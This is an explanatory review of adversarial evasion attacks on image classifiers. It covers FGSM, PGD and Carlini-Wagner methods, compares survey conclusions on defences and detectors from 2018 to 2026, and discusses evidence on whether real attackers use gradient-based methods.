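# Adversarial attacks on neural network classifiers: what the surveys conclude, and how far defences and detectors hold

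## Evasion attacks and how they are described

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained machine-learning model so that the model gives a wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example. In the standard case, the attacker changes the pixel values of a photograph by amounts that a person would not notice, and an image classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly gives it another label, often with high confidence. Similar attacks work on programs that transcribe speech, filter spam or recognise malicious software, but most of the research concerns images.

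The idea of evasion attacks predates deep learning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces it to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found that gradients make it easy to construct inputs that fool a classifier. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (posted online in 2017), attacked support vector machines and small neural networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, attacked deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". Attackers outside the laboratory often use cruder methods. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose study NIST summarises, found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. Attackers had made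 them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation.

Broadly, defenders can try to make the classifier give the right label despite the change, or they can add a detector, which flags or rejects inputs it classifies as adversarial.

Tests of both often use three image collections. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as truck and airplane. ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

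### Scores, loss and gradient

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A CIFAR-10 image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. A neural network multiplies the list by learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, and repeats this through many layers until it has one score per class. These scores are the logits, written $Z(x)$ for an input $x$. The softmax function then converts them into positive numbers that sum to one:

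$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The predicted class is the one with the largest value, and people usually read that value as the network's confidence.

The loss measures how wrong the output is. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the value the network assigned to the correct class. In the example it is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. During training, an algorithm computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. An attacker uses the same method but keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss changes with each *input* value. This gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written $\nabla_x L$. It has one entry per pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that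 value increases. One backward pass through the network produces all 3,072 entries.

### A definition with a distance in it

Write $f(x)$ for the label that the classifier gives to $x$, and $y$ for the true label. An input $x'$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

$$D(x, x') \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \ne y,$$

where $D$ is a stated distance and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The wording varies a little between papers. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, require only that the label differ from the one the classifier gave to $x$. The two versions agree whenever the classifier labelled the original correctly.

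This kind of attack is untargeted, since any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a label $t$ in advance and needs $f(x') = t$. *Wild Patterns* (2017) calls untargeted attacks error-generic and targeted attacks error-specific. Because targeted attacks are harder, researchers tend to report them when proposing an attack, but do better to test against untargeted ones when proposing a defence.

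Nearly all the work on images takes $D$ from one family of distances, the $L_p$ norms. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three in common use:

- $L_0$ is the number of pixels that differ, however large each difference is.
- $L_2$ is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest difference at any single coordinate. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value by up to 8 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

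The size of a perturbation means little unless the norm is given. Turning one pixel of a greyscale image from black to white is a change of size 1 under all three norms. Shifting every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 measures 0.031 under $L_\infty$ and 1.74 under $L_2$, while $L_0$ counts the entire image as changed.

The definition assumes that a change within the budget does not alter the true class. This assumption fails when the budget is large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may move each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into uniform grey, so that no classifier could be right. Small budgets exclude many changes that a person would ignore, such as a slight rotation. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call the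 $L_p$ setting highly limited and a poor match for real threats. They keep it anyway because a model that fails against these small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with fewer restrictions.

A threat model is the set of stated assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and about the norm and budget that limit the perturbation. Carlini and colleagues argue that even researchers with no interest in security should specify one, because a claim of robustness without a threat model is either unfalsifiable or trivially false.

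Poisoning and unfamiliar inputs both fall outside the definition. Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself, whereas evasion leaves the trained model unchanged. An unfamiliar input, such as a photograph of a teapot given to a digit classifier, has no right answer available, but nobody made it to fool the classifier and it need not lie near any digit. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tested an artificial version of this by feeding random noise to an MNIST network, which put more than half its confidence on some digit for 98.35% of the noise images. An adversarial example lies within $\epsilon$ of an ordinary image, which makes it harder to dismiss as unfamiliar.

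Adding random noise to an image is a much weaker attack than changing it adversarially. Szegedy and colleagues could fool a small MNIST network on every training image with changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, while Gaussian noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors in the same network. In another of their comparisons, noise of size 1 left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got about half of them right.

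### Why many small changes add up

A linear classifier is enough to show where that gap comes from. Suppose its score is $w \cdot x$, a weighted sum of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, with every weight either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker has an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, about 0.0314.

The attacker raises each value whose weight is positive and lowers each value whose weight is negative, by the full budget. Each change then adds 0.01 × 0.0314 = 0.000314 to the score. These contributions are small, but they all have the same sign, so 3,072 of them add up to 0.96. If a coin flip decided the direction of each change instead, the contributions would mostly cancel, leaving a total with a typical size of $\sqrt{3072}$ × 0.000314, or about 0.017. The attacker's change and the random one are equally large under every norm above, but if the classifier's decision rested on a margin of 0.5, the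 attacker's change would overturn it and the random one almost never would.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that, in general, the aligned change moves the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ the average size of a weight. The effect of a random change grows only with $\sqrt{n}$, so the aligned change moves the score about $\sqrt{n}$ times as far. That ratio is 55 for CIFAR-10 and over 500 for a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels.

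In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that, for a linear classifier with $d$ inputs, the distance to the decision boundary in a random direction is, with high probability, of the order of $\sqrt{d}$ times the shortest distance. The result also holds for nonlinear classifiers whose boundary is not too sharply curved. If an attacker can optimise only within a randomly chosen $m$-dimensional subspace of the input space, the factor falls to $\sqrt{d/m}$. With 1% of the dimensions, this attacker needs a change only about ten times the minimum.

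High dimension makes small, aimed changes powerful, so a classifier's robustness to random noise is very weak evidence that it will withstand an attack. Whether this effect also explains the vulnerability of deep networks is less settled. Goodfellow and colleagues thought it largely did, because the near-linearity that makes networks easy to train also, in their view, makes them easy to fool. Consistent with this, Carlini and Wagner found that the target class's logit rises almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9.

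*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the linear pieces that make up common networks and found that the path from an image to an adversarial version of it crosses many of them, more than a path in a random direction does. This refutes the assumption that the network is strictly linear around the image. It is weaker evidence against the looser claim that a linear approximation is good enough for an attack, since neighbouring pieces may have similar slopes. Mądry and colleagues also found successful perturbations that point partly against the gradient, which the linear explanation would not predict.

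Other explanations concern what networks learn. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples to "non-robust features", patterns in the data that do predict the label but that tiny changes can flip. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that such patterns are useful in any real sense. More recent work considers superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than its internal representation has dimensions, so that changing one disturbs others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports experiments on toy models and a standard image network, suggesting that superposition is at least one cause. In Stevinson and colleagues' synthetic networks, attacks computed from the geometry of superposition closely matched those found by optimisation. They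 claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary, and they still describe the mechanism behind adversarial examples as poorly understood.

### Three attacks

**The fast gradient sign method** applies the linear example to a real network. Goodfellow and colleagues replace the loss near $x$ by its linear approximation, $L(x) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L$ for a change $\delta$. If no entry of $\delta$ may exceed $\epsilon$, the best choice is to move every value by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient entry:

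$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired label and subtracts the gradient step from the input instead of adding it. Both versions require only one gradient computation. On MNIST with a budget of 0.25, the attack raised a simple linear classifier's error rate to 99.9%. It also fooled a stronger network on 89.4% of images, with 97.6% average confidence in the wrong answers. Its weakness is that it takes a single step, so if the loss curves within the permitted region, following the gradient at the starting point may produce a mediocre adversarial example.

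**Projected gradient descent** (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient before each one. Mądry and colleagues use this $L_\infty$ version:

1. Start from a random point within $\epsilon$ of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss there, and move every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Project back into the permitted region: if a value has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its original, reset it to the nearest allowed value. Values must also stay within the valid pixel range.
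4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times. Optionally, start again from another random point and keep the best result.

Their hardest test on CIFAR-10 used a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, with 20 steps of size 2. Without projection, those steps could change a pixel by 40, so the projection is needed to keep the change within the budget. Other norms use a different projection and step, but the same loop.

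Projected gradient descent (PGD) is not guaranteed to find the worst permitted input, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found peaks that were far apart but nearly equal in height. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. The conjecture assumes that the gradients are informative. Under gradient masking, where a defence makes its gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples, PGD can fail even though the model remains just as vulnerable.

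**The Carlini-Wagner attack** has no fixed budget. It looks for the *smallest* change that produces a chosen label $t$. Szegedy and colleagues had already posed the problem this way, and Carlini and Wagner worked out a form that ordinary gradient descent can solve well. Their $L_2$ version minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\big)$$

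The first term keeps the change small. The second compares the target's logit with the highest of the others. If the target's logit is 2 and the highest other logit is 5, $\ell$ is 3, and gradient descent reduces it. Once the target's logit is higher than all the others by at least $\kappa$, the second term stops falling and only the size of the change is left to reduce. The parameter $\kappa$ therefore sets how confident the misclassification is. When $\kappa$ is zero, the image barely crosses into the target class. Increasing $\kappa$ moves the image further into that class but requires a larger change.

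The constant $c$ balances the two terms. If it is too small, the distance term dominates and the label never changes, and if it is too large, the search crosses the boundary too quickly and ends at an image farther from the original than necessary. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest $c$ that succeeds usually works best. They find it by binary search over 20 values, running 10,000 descent steps for each. To keep pixels valid, they write each one as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1)$, which lies between 0 and 1 for any $w$, and optimise over $w$. They then round to whole pixel levels and correct any degradation this causes.

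The attack uses logits because softmax outputs are almost flat when a network is confident. A loss built on softmax outputs therefore has a tiny gradient near the original image and a large one near the adversarial image. Carlini and Wagner measured these at about one millionth and one half, so no single $c$ works for both. They compared seven candidate losses, and the worst needed about three times as much distortion as the best. Later attacks on detectors also depend heavily on choosing a loss whose gradient the optimiser can use.

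### What the attacker knows

All three attacks need gradients, so in their basic form they are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the full model, including its parameters and any detector. A black-box attacker doesn't know the parameters but can, for example, query the model and learn from its replies. NIST separates score-based attacks, in which the model returns confidence values that the attacker can use to estimate a gradient, from decision-based attacks, in which the model returns only the final label and the attacker searches along the decision boundary. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In gray-box attacks, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

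The other way needs no queries to the target. The attacker trains a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it, and submits the resulting adversarial example to the target. This works because of transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Szegedy and colleagues saw it even between networks trained on separate halves of the MNIST data. The effect can be modest when the changes are as small as possible. Such examples made for one of their networks fooled a similar, smaller one 20.3% of the time. High-confidence examples, made with a large $\kappa$, tend to transfer better.

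A white-box attacker is assumed to know the classifier's parameters. Carlini and colleagues defend this assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure when everything about it except a small, replaceable key is public. Resistance to a white-box attacker also implies resistance to a black-box one, but the reverse does not hold.

An adaptive attack is designed against a specific defence after that defence has been fully specified. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) identifies the choice of loss function as the key component of such an attack. Running PGD with default settings against a new detector can be a white-box attack without being adaptive, if the loss does not account for the detector.

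### Robust accuracy and detection rates

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the worst permitted perturbation. Finding that perturbation is usually intractable, so researchers run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. A stronger attack might have succeeded on some of those inputs, so the count gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a lower bound requires a proof.

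Results from Mądry and colleagues show how much the estimate can vary. The figures below are all for one CIFAR-10 network, which they trained on adversarial examples with their correct labels (adversarial training). All the attacks have the same budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Access | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, made on a copy trained only on unaltered images | Transfer | 86.0% |
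| PGD, 7 steps, made on an independently trained copy, also hardened | Transfer | 64.2% |
| Fast gradient sign | White-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | White-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | White-box | 45.8% |

A tester who had tried only the first transfer attack could have reported that the classifier was nearly invulnerable. The table shows only that the true robust accuracy is at most 45.8%.

Evaluating a detector requires two rates. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that it correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unmodified inputs that it wrongly flags. Most detectors compute a score and flag any input whose score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so either rate can be made to look good on its own. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested two early detectors on CIFAR-10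 and found that catching 70% of attacks meant a false positive rate of 40%. In a stream of 10,000 images of which ten are adversarial, a detector with these rates would catch about seven and raise about 4,000 false alarms.

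## What the major surveys conclude about attacks and defences

Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, estimated that the field had produced more than 2,300 papers in six years. Few people can follow that many, so newcomers depend on surveys to learn which attacks matter and which defences work. Two surveys by Naveed Akhtar, Ajmal Mian and co-authors, from 2018 and 2021, are a good place to start because they show how the same group changed its view of defences in response to new evidence.

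### The survey of 2018

*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) covers attack methods, attacks on physical objects and online services, theories of why adversarial examples exist, and defences. Most of the work it reviews was less than two years old at the time.

The surveys cover much more than attacks that make small changes to every pixel. Su and colleagues changed a single pixel per image and fooled three networks on 70.97% of the images they tested. Their search starts with 400 candidate changes, each a position and a colour. It alters them at random and keeps the versions that best shift the network's output probabilities, so it needs no gradient. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed universal perturbations, single patterns that will probably fool a network when an attacker adds them to any image.

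Akhtar and Mian sort defences by what the defender changes. A defender can modify the training or the input, modify the network itself, or leave the network unchanged and attach an external model at test time. They divide the last two groups by aim. A complete defence tries to let the network do its original task, such as classification, correctly on adversarial examples. A detection-only method flags adversarial examples so that the system can reject them.

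| What the defender changes | Complete defence | Detection only |
|---|---|---|
| Training or input (not split by aim) | Adversarial training; JPEG compression of the image | – |
| The network | Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own output probabilities | An extra output class for adversarial examples; a subnetwork that labels inputs clean or adversarial |
| An external add-on | A network in front of the classifier that removes perturbations | Feature squeezing; MagNet |

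Feature squeezing runs the classifier on the image and on a smoothed copy with fewer colour levels, and flags the image if the predictions differ widely. MagNet learns what clean images look like, rejects inputs that lie far from them, and shifts the rest towards them before classification. Akhtar and Mian class MagNet as detection only, although it also corrects inputs. Their own add-on against universal perturbations, which they class as a complete defence, uses a detector to decide when the classifier should receive the corrected image. The split between detection-only methods and complete defences is a rough guide, since a single system can both detect and correct adversarial inputs.

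Akhtar and Mian's most emphatic conclusion is that adversarial attacks are a real threat, and they base it on several demonstrations. Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute model and used it to attack classifiers that MetaMind, Amazon and Google hosted online. They saw only the label returned for each image, yet MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of their adversarial examples, Amazon's 96.19% and Google's 88.94%. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle that an ImageNet classifier labelled a rifle from many angles. Another group fooled a road sign classifier by putting stickers on signs, but Lu and colleagues found that the same attack did not fool YOLO 9000 or Faster R-CNN, two standard networks for locating objects in a scene.

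They also conclude that vulnerability is general, since attacks succeed against several types of network and on tasks other than classification, and that adversarial examples often transfer, especially between similar architectures. They find no agreement on the causes, but still conclude that linearity contributes, based on the number of independent papers that identify it as a cause. This is weak support, and Akhtar and Mian themselves cite Tanay and Griffin, who found image classes on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples.

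Finally, Akhtar and Mian conclude that attackers can adapt to a defence and break it. Carlini and Wagner had already broken the MagNet defence with only slightly larger perturbations. Nayebi and Ganguli modelled a network on biological neurons, but Brendel and Bethge traced its apparent robustness to the limited numerical precision of the computation. Once they stabilised the arithmetic, the attacks worked again. Akhtar and Mian ask anyone who proposes a defence to estimate how well it would withstand obvious countermeasures.

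Akhtar and Mian name Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks as the only extensively evaluated defences at the time. These networks reached 89% accuracy on MNIST at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3 and 45% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Kolter and Wong proved that their network had more than 90% accuracy on MNIST against any attacker, but only at a budget of 0.1, and their method took too much computation for larger networks. Akhtar and Mian nevertheless end by hoping that so much research would bring "considerable robustness".

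### What had changed by 2021

Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) review work from 2018 onward in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*. Over 3,000 papers on attacks and defences had appeared since then, so they concentrate on peer-reviewed work from leading venues. They identified more than 400 relevant papers in three years of publications at six of these venues. About 74% of those at machine-learning venues dealt with defences, compared with 40% at computer-vision venues. Vision researchers were more interested in attacks, particularly black-box ones.

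The surveys' classification of defences changed slightly between 2018 and 2021. In 2018, they grouped adversarial training with JPEG compression. In 2021, they classed adversarial training as a change to the model, gave input cleaning its own category, and had a category for external modules that consisted mainly of detectors. They also treated certified defences separately. These defences come with a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget can change the label, though the proof usually covers only one norm.

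The verdict on defences is much harsher than in 2018. Akhtar and colleagues consider adversarial training the most promising approach. They say most later strategies rest on ad hoc rules and heuristics, and that stronger attacks have broken many of them, including thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues defeated in 2020. They add that a model adversarially trained against $L_\infty$ perturbations can remain vulnerable to perturbations under another norm, and that several papers found the robustness from adversarial training generalises poorly to new data.

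Akhtar and colleagues are less favourable to detectors. They write that detection was becoming slightly less popular at the leading venues, and suggest that its ad hoc nature may be the reason. This is their impression of the literature, since they give no count of detection papers. It also concerns what researchers chose to work on, so it is weak evidence about whether any particular detector fails.

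Researchers were still proposing new detectors. Some looked for objects that did not fit their surroundings, others traced activations through the network, and one used methods for finding messages hidden in images. Qin and colleagues tried to reconstruct each image from the class the network had assigned to it, on the assumption that an adversarial example would reconstruct badly. They then built an attack that evaded their own detector. Against one type of network, the successful adversarial images had begun to look to humans like the target class. This result is more informative than a high detection rate because it shows what an attacker has to give up to evade the detector.

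The 2021 survey reports that, for black-box attacks that query the target, the literature treated 20,000 to more than 100,000 queries per image as reasonable for an imperceptible change to an ImageNet-sized photograph, and about 1,000 for a 32-by-32-pixel image. NIST gives fewer than 1,000 queries as typical of recent methods. Part of the gap is probably real progress, but the larger range also includes the queries needed to refine a perturbation until nobody can see it, which takes many more than getting a wrong label within a fixed budget.

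When the attacker relies on transfer, lowering the target's accuracy by 40 to 50 percentage points at an $L_\infty$ budget of 15/255 counted as a good result. The drop depends heavily on architecture. As a rough guide, perturbations computed on Inception-v3 lower the accuracy of its close relative Inception-v4 by about 50 points and that of the less similar ResNet-50 by about 25.

Akhtar and colleagues object to how researchers obtain such numbers. Researchers usually compute perturbations on one ImageNet model and test them on another. Both models learned from the same photographs and sort them into the same 1,000 classes, so the attacker in effect knows the target's training data. Akhtar and colleagues argue that this violates the meaning of "black-box", and that the target should have different training data and possibly an unknown number of labels. The tests still count as black-box under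 a looser definition, which requires only that the attacker not know the target's parameters. Under either definition, they probably overstate how well an attack would transfer to a company's private model.

### Accuracy and robustness

The two surveys differ most on how robustness relates to clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unmodified images. In 2018 Akhtar and Mian described an experiment in which Rozsa and colleagues ran three early attacks on eight ImageNet networks, from AlexNet to ResNet-152. The more accurate networks were generally harder to fool. The 2021 survey reports nearly the opposite. Methods that withstood stronger attacks had proportionally lower clean accuracy, which the survey calls a major challenge.

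Both observations can be true. Rozsa's experiment compared how easily fairly weak attacks succeeded against networks that had all had ordinary training. The later evidence compares ordinary networks with networks trained to withstand strong attacks, and that training seems to reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs.

Tsipras and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy on clean images to the non-robust features described earlier. Suppose the outline of an object gives the right label for 90% of images, and no permitted perturbation can alter it. Using faint textures as well would raise accuracy to 97%, but an attacker can change them to suggest the wrong label. A network that uses both gets 97% on clean images and may do very badly under attack, while one that ignores the textures gets 90% with or without an attack. Adversarial training pushes the network towards ignoring the textures, so it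 loses seven percentage points of clean accuracy even if the training works perfectly.

Akhtar and colleagues also cite papers that find the opposite, that better generalisation brings better robustness, and leave the dispute open. The NIST taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) calls the trade-off between accuracy and robustness inherent but lists its full characterisation as an open research problem. It recommends plotting every defence by both clean accuracy and robustness, which makes it easy to distinguish methods that improve one without harming the other from methods that only trade one for the other.

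### Other surveys, up to 2026

Other general surveys differ in scope and in how they classify defences. *Wild Patterns*, by Biggio and Roli, starts its history with attacks on spam filters and covers poisoning as well as evasion. In a widely cited 2019 survey, Yuan and colleagues sort defences by timing. Proactive defences make a network more robust before anyone attacks it, while reactive defences, which include detectors, deal with adversarial examples after the network has been trained.

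The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, last updated in March 2025, is broader than any of these. It covers generative models as well as classifiers, and attacks on privacy and availability as well as evasion. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Surveys define basic terms differently. For example, Akhtar and colleagues classify NIST's gray-box attacker as a white-box attacker with restricted knowledge. Readers comparing success rates across papers have to check which definitions each paper uses.

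On the main points NIST and the 2021 survey agree. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that looked good under weak attacks and fell to stronger ones. They name three classes that have proved resilient:

- adversarial training;
- randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the input and returns the most common prediction, with a proof of robustness under the $L_2$ norm;
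- formal verification, which uses mathematical proof methods to check a network's output for every input in a region.

All three have costs. Adversarial training and smoothing reduce clean accuracy, and formal verification is hard to scale to large networks.

NIST's 2025 report is more pessimistic about detectors than the 2021 survey. Vassilev and colleagues cite the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner bypassed in 2017, and they conclude from a theoretical result by Tramèr that detecting adversarial examples is as difficult as building a defence. This is a much stronger objection than the earlier one that detectors were ad hoc.

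Surveys from 2025 and 2026 are mostly more specialised. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) still covers computer vision broadly, but gives equal attention to protective uses of adversarial perturbations, for example against generative models. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, cover only these protective uses. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) covers a single family of attacks that took up a few paragraphs in 2018. Kilany and Mahfouz (2025), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, review systems that decide whether two photographs show the same person. They also find that adversarial training is the most popular defence and that it protects against some attacks but not others.

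In 2018, Akhtar and Mian hoped for models robust enough for safety-critical and security-critical use. That hope has been met only in part. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 45% at that time, and the best classifiers have since passed 70% on the same test. The gain is substantial, but it applies to tiny images, one norm and one small perturbation budget. In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues still described designing models that resist evasion while staying accurate as an open problem.

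### How much a survey can prove

Survey writers seldom re-run the defences they cover, so a survey usually doesn't independently confirm the results it lists. For example, the 2018 survey credits a detector based on the statistics of a network's convolution filters with catching more than 85% of adversarial images. That figure comes from the detector's designers and holds for the attacks they chose. Carlini and Wagner had already bypassed the same detector, along with nine others.

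The 2021 survey has a similar problem. Its discussion notes that the thirteen defences were broken, but its chapter on defences still presents some of them as ordinary proposals. These include k-winners-take-all, which replaces a network's usual activation function with a discontinuous one, and mixup inference, which blends the input with other images before classifying it. A reader of that chapter alone would not learn that either had failed. Restricting the survey to leading venues did not exclude the thirteen defences, because they had appeared at such venues.

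Published measurements don't support Kilany and Mahfouz's statement that designers are responding to white-box attacks by creating models that these attacks cannot deceive. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network still misclassified more than half of its CIFAR-10 images under a white-box attack.

Agreement between surveys is also weaker evidence than it seems, because several surveys may be repeating the same experiment. Akhtar and colleagues observe that later reviews often follow the 2018 survey closely, and the definitions in Kilany and Mahfouz's survey resemble those in the 2018 survey.

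The surveys are much more reliable when they report that a defence failed than when they repeat its designers' success rate. Anyone can confirm a failure by running the classifier on the adversarial example and seeing the wrong label. A defence that seems to work has only survived the attacks that people have tried.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran their own experiments for their survey, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They collected more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested those in each category under the same conditions. For the attacks below, they computed perturbations on a ResNet-50 network, with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps, and tried them on other models. The entries are the percentages of adversarial images that each model misclassified.

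| Attack | Ordinary network (VGG-16) | Denoising defence (HGD) | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated gradient-sign steps | 36.5 | 5.9 | 39.7 |
| The same with momentum | 57.9 | 17.9 | 40.6 |
| GRA, a later attack | 84.6 | 73.6 | 49.7 |

A better attack raises the denoising defence's error rate from 5.9% to 73.6%, under the same budget and still without access to the defence. The adversarially trained network has the highest error rate in the top row and the lowest in the bottom row. Its error rate barely changes between the two, and it may make some of the same errors on unaltered images.

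In the common test, the attack with momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier steps, fooled the thirteen models 38.3% of the time on average. Three later variants did worse, averaging 31.4%, 32.3% and 36.3%. Wang and colleagues conclude that some earlier papers may not have compared methods fairly. Their benchmark does not address the 2021 complaint, however, because the attacker's model and the targets are again ImageNet classifiers.

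Vassilev and colleagues write that results in the field are routinely impossible to compare because papers differ in their assumptions and methods. They want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, though they acknowledge that this is difficult and slow.

### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Akhtar and Mian called the threat real in the sense that attacks work on real systems, which is a separate question from whether anyone outside research uses them. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that actual attackers use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore not prioritised adversarial defences. Its co-author Hyrum Anderson later co-wrote the NIST taxonomy, so this criticism comes from inside the field.

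Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failure reports, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, the source of the cropped and blurred images described earlier. In a presentation of the work, they said the model was uncertain about 9,000 samples in July 2022 alone, though NIST's summary gives the figure as 4,600. The vast majority of these samples were unlike anything in the training data.

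A 2021 contest supports the same conclusion. Participants had to get phishing pages past a detector they could only query, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-place team 608, and both relied entirely on their knowledge of phishing. The third-place team was the first to submit a solution and the winning team the last. Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, which leaves out the attackers' time and skill.

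Deployed systems also differ from the models in most papers. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defences as layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The early layers block attacks at scale, including those that depend on many queries. The final decision draws on several layers and is delayed, so an attacker gets no immediate feedback. An attack that needs 20,000 queries per image would be hard to carry out there. Research has paid little attention to such conditions. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, they classed 88 as adversarial machine learning. Of these, 78 considered only deep learning, three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

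*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) found it unclear how the standard threat model applies to deployed vision systems, and noted that attackers have other methods. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) added that real attackers don't particularly need to keep their changes imperceptible. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues compared the threat models of the six most studied attacks with how people use AI in practice, because research often studies models in isolation, although they are really parts of larger systems.

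The gap between attacks in research and attacks in practice is especially wide in network intrusion detection, where a classifier looks for hostile traffic. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) concludes that attackers cannot yet practically use these methods to evade such classifiers. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) explains that outsiders can neither see the gradients nor query the system, and that the features of network traffic depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change them as freely as pixels. It also says there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system.

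The sceptics' evidence has weaknesses. An incident database contains only what somebody noticed and reported. The phishing samples came from cases in which the model was uncertain, but a successful gradient attack often makes a model confidently wrong, and pages misclassified that way would not have been in the sample. When Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients, they answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

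Attackers can also work without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could follow much the same strategy as the gradient-based attack by making random changes and keeping the best one each time. The one-pixel attack already worked roughly like this. If random search finds the same weaknesses with more effort, gradients only make the attack easier, and withholding them does not protect the classifier.

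Security researchers have evaded commercial products. Vassilev and colleagues list successes against Cylance's malware detector and Proofpoint's email protection, but classify them as demonstrations that led to no known attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews such cases and argues that a demonstration without malice leaves unclear who would want to carry out the attack and how large the risk is. This is a fair objection to treating every demonstration as a prediction of real attacks, but it does not show that the products were secure.

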